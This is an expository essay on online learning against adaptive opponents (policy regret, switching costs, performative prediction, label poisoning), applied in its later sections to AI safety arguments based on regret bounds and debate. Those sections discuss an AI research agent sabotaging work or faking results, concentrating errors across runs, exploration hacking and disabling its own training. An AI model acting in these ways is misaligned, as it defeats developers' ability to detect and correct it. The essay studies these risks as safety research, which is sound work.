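Suppose a news site shows a reader either clickbait or a serious article every day. On the day after clickbait, the reader ignores whatever the site shows, for a loss of 1. On the day after a serious article, clickbait has a loss of 0 and another serious article has a loss of 0.1. The first day counts as following a serious article. Over 10,000 days, the results are:

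| The site shows | Total loss | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clickbait | 9,999 | 0 | 8,999 |
| Only serious articles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Standard regret ranks the two strategies the wrong way round. It compares the learner's loss with

Σ f_t(w_1, …, w_{t−1}, u),

which replaces the learner's current choice with u but keeps the opponent's reaction to the earlier choices. After a day of clickbait, a serious article would also have had a loss of 1, so the site seems to have missed nothing. As Arora and colleagues put it, such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad."

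They propose policy regret instead:

Policy regret = E[Σ f_t(w_1, …, w_t)] − min over u of Σ f_t(u, …, u).

The second sum is the loss the learner would have had if it had played u from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. Against an oblivious opponent, the two kinds of regret are the same.

Standard regret is still meaningful when a learner's models change its data. Farina and Perdomo study a learner whose examples are drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on all the models it has used so far. They prove that if a deterministic learner has low standard regret, its sequence of models is performatively stable, meaning that no fixed model would have had an expected loss lower by more than Regret_T/T per round on the data those models produced. The proof resembles online-to-batch conversion, and it works because regret bounds for methods such as gradient descent hold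 even if the opponent sees the current choice before setting the loss. With D = G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, gradient descent with a shrinking step size is stable to within 0.015 per round.

Farina and Perdomo argue that this explains why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops, in which every retraining changes the data enough to require another. But a stable model can still have a high loss. Showing only clickbait is stable, because no other choice looks better on the data it produces, yet its total loss is almost the highest possible. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which the stable solutions have the highest possible loss.

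### No learner can handle every reaction

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret sublinear against every adaptive opponent. Let y be an action the learner plays in the first round with probability p > 0. The opponent sets all losses to 0 in the first round. In all later rounds, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner played y in the first round, and 0 otherwise.

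The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1), while playing any other action in every round would have given zero loss, so its policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With two actions, the learner must play one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so the opponent can force a policy regret of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The standard regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in every round.

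An opponent can also exploit a learner whose first choice is reversible. EXP3 is a version of Hedge for the bandit setting, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it played. Suppose the opponent simulates EXP3 from the learner's past actions and sets each action's loss to its current probability under EXP3. These probabilities converge to equal values, so with two actions EXP3 loses about 1/2 per round. But if the learner had played one action throughout, the simulated EXP3 would have lowered that action's probability, and the total loss would have been sublinear.

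### Holding each action for a block

The first-round trap works only if the opponent never forgets. Against an opponent that remembers only the last m actions, a learner can achieve sublinear policy regret by changing its action less often. Arora and colleagues start with any bandit algorithm whose standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J) against adaptive opponents. They divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. The algorithm chooses one action per block, the learner plays it throughout the block, and the algorithm receives only the average loss. For losses between 0 and 1, policy regret is then at most

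τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by the length of a block. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the losses can still depend on the previous block's action. After those rounds, the losses are the same as if the learner had always played the current action, so standard and policy regret agree. The last term covers any rounds left over after the last full block.

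For EXP3 with k actions, R(J) is √(7Jk ln k), and Arora and colleagues choose a block length of τ = (T/(7k ln k))^(1/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, each block has about 47 rounds. The first two terms of the policy regret bound are about 21,300 each, so the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. EXP3's bound on standard regret for the same game is about 3,100. The policy regret bound grows like T^(2/3).

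In the news example, the average loss over a block reflects the reader's reaction, so the algorithm can learn from it. A 47-day block of serious articles that follows clickbait has an average loss of 0.12, because only the first day is bad. A block of clickbait that follows serious articles has an average loss of 0.98.

The learner doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. If it knows m, it can ignore the losses from the first m rounds of each block. The remaining losses don't depend on earlier blocks, so Arora and colleagues need only a regret bound against oblivious opponents. For linear losses, the policy regret bound then grows only as m^(1/3).

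Arora and colleagues also apply the method to losses that are convex in the current choice, where the rate becomes T^(4/5). But the block's average loss must also be convex in the action held throughout the block, and convexity in the current choice doesn't guarantee this. For example, the loss −w_{t−1}w_t is linear in w_t, but it becomes −w² if the learner keeps playing w, which is not convex.

Recent work on games uses the same ideas. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents whose strategy is a fixed function of the learner's last m strategies, so the opponent's response settles once the learner has repeated a strategy m times. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows comparators that react to the history of play. Regret against these comparators also grows linearly in the worst case if memory is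 unlimited.

### Switching costs

The simplest opponent with a memory charges the learner 1 for every change of action and is otherwise oblivious. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, compared the best possible policy regret against such opponents. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the rates are:

| Opponent | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only its own loss |
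|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a switching cost | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Any reaction to the last two actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Any adaptive opponent | T | T |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. When the learner sees every action's loss, lazy versions of Hedge can keep the √T rate while rarely switching actions, but a bandit learner has to switch to find out which action is better.

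To prove this, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use two actions whose losses follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 when T, the number of rounds, is a million. A learner that stays with one action observes only a random walk. When it switches, it observes the gap mixed with a random step of size about 1, so it needs roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches to detect the gap, and these add 10,000 to its loss. A learner that switches much less often has to guess, and a wrong guess adds 0.01 per round, which also comes to 10,000 over a million rounds.

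A random walk with steps of size 1 typically moves about 1,000 away from its start in a million rounds, so this proof needs losses that can drift without a fixed limit. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) removed that requirement in *Bandits with Switching Costs*. In their version, each value adds a random step to the value from an earlier round, not necessarily the previous one. They choose these earlier rounds so that no value in a million rounds is the sum of more than 20 steps. With small enough steps, the losses almost always stay between 0 and 1. The regret is still of order k^(1/3) T^(2/3) for k actions, up to logarithmic factors, so the blocking method's rate is essentially the best possible.

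The dependence between rounds is essential. If losses are i.i.d., a learner can test each action in one long run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that it can then achieve regret close to √T with only about log log T switches.

An opponent that remembers two actions can force the slower rate even on a learner that sees every loss. It delays the losses by one round, so each round's loss depends only on the previous two actions and is the same whichever action the learner takes now. The learner therefore learns no more from seeing the full loss function than from seeing its own loss.

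### Smooth and small reactions

Another approach limits how abruptly the opponent can react. Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high. If the app predicts x, the actual delay is 1 − x/2. The app first predicts 0, then each day predicts the delay it observed the day before, so its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on. They approach 2/3, the only prediction that matches the delay it produces. The sum of the squared errors never exceeds 4/3, however long the app runs.

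*Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls such problems continuous online learning. When the learner plays x, the opponent must respond with the loss function f_x, whose gradient at any given point must change continuously with x. In one example, a robot learns to imitate an expert, and its current policy determines which situations it encounters. A variation budget is of little use here because the amount of variation depends on the learner. For instance, the losses stay the same if the robot never changes its policy.

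Their main theorem is that, for convex losses, achieving sublinear dynamic regret is equivalent to finding a fixed point, a decision x that minimises the loss function f_x it causes. In the road example, the fixed point is 2/3. Finding one in general is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known. A fixed point is stable, but another decision may have a lower loss once the opponent has reacted to it.

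Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Farina and Perdomo discuss an example that we can restate in terms of traffic on a road. Suppose all drivers avoid the road when an app predicts a delay above 1/2, which makes the actual delay 0, and all of them use it otherwise, which makes the delay 1. If the app predicts yesterday's delay, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and are wrong by 1 every day. If it predicts the average of all past delays instead, its predictions approach 1/2 and its squared error approaches 1/4, the lowest that any fixed prediction can achieve. In this example, the average over the learner's models is nearly stable and nearly optimal.

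Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, limit the size of the reaction instead of its memory or smoothness. They assume that the learner's whole history can change an action's expected loss in round t by at most ε_t, and that over any interval of n rounds these limits add up to at most a constant times √n. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, chooses among A experts and sees all the losses. Its main theorem gives three bounds:

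- Regret against a chosen baseline strategy is of order log² T in any environment.
- If reactions are limited as assumed, regret against the best expert is of order √(T log A) · log² T.
- If losses are i.i.d. and one expert is better than all others by at least Δ, regret against that expert is of order (log A · log² T)/Δ.

These bounds are for standard regret, but the assumption also controls policy regret. If the learner had played u throughout, the different history could have changed u's total loss by at most the sum of the ε_t, so policy regret is at most standard regret plus a constant times √T. The same argument works for ordinary Hedge, whose bound doesn't have the extra factor of log² T (about 190 for a million rounds).

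The assumption rules out many realistic reactions. A reader who becomes bored after a day of clickbait can change the loss by 1 in every round, and a switching cost can do the same. The assumption fits learners with little influence, such as a small investor whose trades hardly move prices.

### Learning from one's own labels

Dmitriev and colleagues use a "replay adversary" to model what happens when a model trains on its own past outputs. (This is different from the replay used to prevent forgetting.) In each round, the learner commits to a rule, and the adversary then shows it an input with a label. The label is either the correct one or one that the learner's earlier rules gave that input, and the learner isn't told which. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the label shown is correct.

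Learning a threshold is much harder in this setting. With N possible inputs, a learner that always receives correct labels needs to make only about log₂ N mistakes. Suppose the learner here has tried the thresholds 500 and 750 and doesn't yet know the true label of 600. Those two rules label 600 differently, so any label the opponent shows could come from an old rule, and the learner can never find out which label is correct. The opponent can ask about 600 in every round and force a number of mistakes proportional to T.

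A more cautious learner starts by labelling everything 0, and lowers its threshold only when it sees an input with the label 1 that it currently labels 0. None of its earlier rules labelled that input 1, so the label must be correct. Each such mistake lowers the threshold by at least one input, so there are at most N mistakes. An opponent can force that many by showing the inputs from largest to smallest, all with the label 1. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that every learner makes on the order of N mistakes in the worst case. For N = 1,000, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes instead of about 10.

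The paper's main theorem generalises this to any class of yes-or-no rules. The Extended Threshold dimension of the class gives the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee against an adaptive replay adversary. For thresholds on N inputs, this dimension is of order N. It can be arbitrarily large even when the Littlestone dimension is constant. If the inputs are i.i.d. draws, the expected number of mistakes for thresholds grows only like log T, up to a limit of order N.

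*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) studies a similar problem in text generation. An algorithm receives strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new strings from that language. If the possible languages can be listed one after another, the algorithm can still succeed when some of the strings it receives are its own past outputs (replay). For at least one collection of languages too large to list this way, an algorithm can succeed without replay but not with it.

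### Poisoned labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study attackers who alter the labels in a data stream to make a model fail as it trains. They prove that a linear learner's accuracy can collapse suddenly once the attack exceeds a critical strength. Their experiments with convolutional networks on real images were consistent with the theory.

A regret bound still holds when an attacker alters the labels in the data stream, because it covers every sequence of losses. But it compares the learner with the best fixed predictor of the altered labels, which may be useless for predicting the correct ones. Margiotta and colleagues point out that continual learning normally has no such attacker.

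### Which results cover neural networks

Most of these theorems don't apply to ordinary network training. The results on switching costs and bounded reactions assume a finite list of actions, the results on replay cover classes of rules learned by special algorithms, and continuous online learning assumes convex losses.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, prove a result that does include networks. They assume that the data react to a network's predictions rather than its weights, so they need the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions. Their example is a social media site where users edit and resubmit posts that the site's filter has rejected. Repeated retraining approaches a stable classifier if

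√(Cε) · M/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the predictions change, and C limits how much less common any kind of input can become. M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and γ is the loss's curvature with respect to the prediction. For half the squared error and a single output between 0 and 1, M and γ are both 1. If no kind of input becomes less than half as common, C is 2, so ε must be below 1/2.

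The theorem guarantees convergence to a stable classifier if any average of two allowed prediction functions is also allowed. Networks of a fixed size generally don't satisfy this condition, so retraining is only guaranteed to come close to a stable classifier. The proof also assumes an optimisation oracle that finds the exact global minimum at each retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a weaker guarantee that gradient methods on smooth non-convex losses reach points where the gradient is small on the data the model itself produces.

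Farina and Perdomo's theorem requires only a deterministic learner with low standard regret, so we can combine it with the near-convexity results for very wide networks. In the earlier example with a million hidden units and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 320, so the sequence of networks is stable to within 0.032 per round, compared with other networks in the small ball around the starting weights. This holds however the networks' outputs change the data, but it gives no bound on policy regret. The blocking method doesn't directly provide one either, because the loss would have to be nearly convex in the weights even when the weights' effect on the data is included.

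## Low average regret and mistakes that cannot be undone

Some AI safety researchers use regret bounds to argue that a deployed AI system will stay safe if its developers keep training it. The argument has three premises:

- Training continues on the decisions the system makes in use, so the training data keep up with changes in its inputs.
- The training method has low regret, so errors are rare on average.
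- Each error does little harm, so rare errors are acceptable.

The argument goes back to *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A setting is low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than retraining takes. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreversible harm, for example if an AI system seizes resources or corrupts its own training. Christiano treats the low-stakes case as a separate and easier part of the alignment problem, where the main difficulty is finding a good training objective.

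Call a system aligned if it does what people want. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y in round t and then acts as an aligned system would in every later round. Let ρ be the most that a single output can change this utility, and let k be the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. The goal is to come within order ρk√T of the total utility of an aligned system.

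The proof uses another telescoping sum. Let y_t be the system's output and y*_t the aligned output. Outputting y_t and behaving well afterwards is the same as starting to behave well in round t + 1, so U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). When we sum the differences U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), everything cancels except the gap between an aligned system's utility and the actual one. For convex losses, a fixed aligned comparator and k = 1, online gradient descent keeps this sum to order ρ√T.

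Unlike standard regret, this sum includes the later effects of each decision, but the impossibility result for policy regret still applies to it. In the first-round trap, one bad action causes a loss of T − 1, so ρ is T − 1 and the bound is useless. The argument therefore depends on ρ being small. It also needs a training signal that reflects U_t, and Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate U_t exactly, since some consequences appear only years later.

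### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

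The developers train the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and training rewards the one that convinces a judge. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
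4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

To support the third claim, the developers use debate to evaluate every action and retrain the agent every k steps. Christiano's bound assumes a perfect training objective. For an imperfect one, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T over T decisions. With ρ = k = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, both terms are 1,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100,000. Because the second term grows in proportion to T, the bound never falls below 0.001 per decision.

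Slow retraining also weakens the bound. If k is 1,000, the first term is a million after a million decisions, so the bound allows an error on every decision. For convex losses, k learners that take turns would do better. Each handles T/k decisions, so their total regret is of order ρ√(kT), or about 32,000.

Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. They present it as a way to identify the missing research.

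### Which errors the bound allows

Even with a perfect objective and immediate retraining, regret of √T over a million decisions allows 1,000 complete errors, and the bound does not restrict which decisions they affect. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same objection that online training gives an average-case bound, so single errors can still occur.

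Suppose that 1,000 of the million decisions are critical, and an error in one of them does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error. If 1,000 errors fall at random, they affect one critical decision on average, and the expected harm is about a million. If they all fall on critical decisions, the harm is a billion. The bound allows for this, because ρ is a million and ρ√T is a billion, but the setting is no longer low-stakes.

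Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, as if the agent had chosen it. They argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one run, more than the error rate allows. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.001 and Z is 10. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an average of one error per run could also mean ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others.

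The defence therefore works only if the agent can't coordinate its errors. Resetting the data centre removes messages left by earlier runs, but it leaves the weights unchanged. A model that failed only on questions about one topic would concentrate its errors without any communication between runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that runs might coordinate simply because they use the same underlying system. They also note that further training could make the agent capable of sabotage with fewer bad actions.

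Harm can occur without any obvious error. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau gives the example of a research assistant whose answers all look reasonable but consistently steer its users away from one line of research. Christiano likewise warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

### An opponent inside the learner

In online learning theory, the opponent chooses the losses and the learner follows its update rule. A model that fails only at chosen moments resembles an adaptive opponent, because the timing of its losses depends on what it has observed. But its behaviour is encoded in the weights w_t, which are part of the learner, and the theory assumes there is no opponent inside the learner.

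A regret bound that held for the network on every sequence of losses would still limit this model's total loss, because the bound doesn't depend on why a loss occurs. But it would limit only the loss that the developers measure. If the model fails only in ways the judge can't detect, the measured loss is zero and training won't correct the failures.

The bound also assumes that the update rule keeps running and gets informative data. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case may need evidence that the agent won't disable its own training. They are more concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They don't yet know how to rule this out, and call it a major gap.

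### Whether the bound applies to the networks in use

Christiano acknowledges that the √T bound is proved only for convex losses. The known results for deep networks need extreme width, special algorithms or a weaker goal such as small gradients, so none of them covers the networks in these safety arguments. Pfau makes a similar point about proofs that training converges. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring and regulating AI risk, has the same limitation. It guarantees that average regret falls like log T/T, but only for strongly convex objectives.

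Christiano replies that poor optimisation hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right comparator is the best model that training can find. He expects a similar bound to hold against that model. In 2021 he knew of no experiments that contradicted this, but was prepared to reconsider if some did.

Loss of plasticity is evidence of that kind. In the ImageNet experiment of Dohare and colleagues, the network's early results show that a better model was learnable on the later tasks, but continued training failed to find it. L2 regularisation prevented the decline there, so the problem may be avoidable, but a safety case would need to show that the training method being used avoids it.

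The aligned comparator also changes as the model becomes more capable. Christiano expects similar methods to handle this. They do for convex losses, but the regret bound then grows with the comparator's path length.

### Asking a mentor

Adding up losses is the wrong objective when a single error can be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* instead multiplies the payoffs from each round. Each payoff is the probability that the agent's action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million decisions is 37%.

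The agent can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do with the current input. It never observes the payoffs, because people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for total regret, not just average regret per round, to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

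In general, an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions has worst-case regret that tends to 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The proof divides this range into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer about one section.

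For example, with a million rounds, two actions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. On average, it chooses the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. The risk that a wrong action causes catastrophe rises from zero at the edge of a section to one in 20,000 in the middle, and averages one in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about one in 77,000.

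Two assumptions together make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. The second, called local generalisation, is that using the mentor's answer for one input on another input changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The impossible case satisfies local generalisation, but its number of sections grows without limit as T grows, so its VC dimension is infinite.

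The algorithm runs Hedge on a list of representative policies and asks the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also asks whenever Hedge proposes an action that the mentor has not recommended for any nearby input. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the extra questions limit the risk of each one. For inputs with n dimensions, the bounds for a million rounds are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

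| Dimensions | Regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | about 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, the agent may ask the mentor about 72% of its decisions and still have a weak guarantee. The guarantee is also limited by the quality of the mentor. Buhl and colleagues turn to debate because people may be unable to judge a superhuman system's actions. If so, a suitable human mentor may not exist.

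*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions can have permanent effects. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Without help, it can only guess, as in the first-round trap. With a mentor and similar assumptions, both regret and the number of questions are sublinear. Regret here compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it includes the lasting effects of early mistakes.

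An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain for a reward of zero or act for a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. Acting is worthwhile for one familiar input, and the reward for acting changes gradually with distance from that input. Their agent achieves sublinear regret by acting only in a region around the familiar input, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. The guarantee requires i.i.d. inputs from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover the changing data that online training is supposed to handle. They also prove that sublinear regret is impossible if every input is too far from the familiar one.

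### Updates that change or correct the model

Training during deployment may also change what a model is trying to do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways this could happen. Developers may lose control over how the model generalises from new data, the model may reflect on its objectives and revise them, or goals may spread between copies through shared memory or online learning. Developers would then learn less from pre-release tests about the model people use. These risks are much more severe if the updates are hard to interpret and can move the model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested.

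The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares the loss of safe behaviour during fine-tuning on harmless data to catastrophic forgetting. Low regret on deployment data wouldn't rule out this loss, since the learner in the worst-case linear regression example had almost no regret and forgot nearly everything. The AISI agenda lists as an open question whether anyone can bound how quickly models forget safety constraints.

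Forgetting isn't inevitable, though. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models to use simulated tools safely and then trained them to be more helpful. On average, 84% of the gain in safety remained. The experiment had only one later stage of training, so it doesn't show what would happen over a long stream of updates. Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, restrict updates to a set of weights that provably preserves the earlier behaviour, but have tested this only in two small simulated environments.

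Continued training also lets developers correct failures that they didn't foresee. This is the main attraction of the low-stakes argument, and it works as long as developers can detect and reverse the failure. Correction also depends on which version of the system keeps running. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permissions before acting. When the permission rules changed, choosing programs by their old test scores left an unsafe one running in 22 of 48 trials, although a correct version was already in storage every time. Choosing by scores on updated tests left no program running that was unsafe on those tests, though separate tests still found three unsafe ones.

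In another experiment, the program in use was already unsafe, and in 14 cases it and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left the system unsafe and returning to the original made it safe. If the rules have changed so much that no stored version passes, Zhang and colleagues pause the system until a new version passes.
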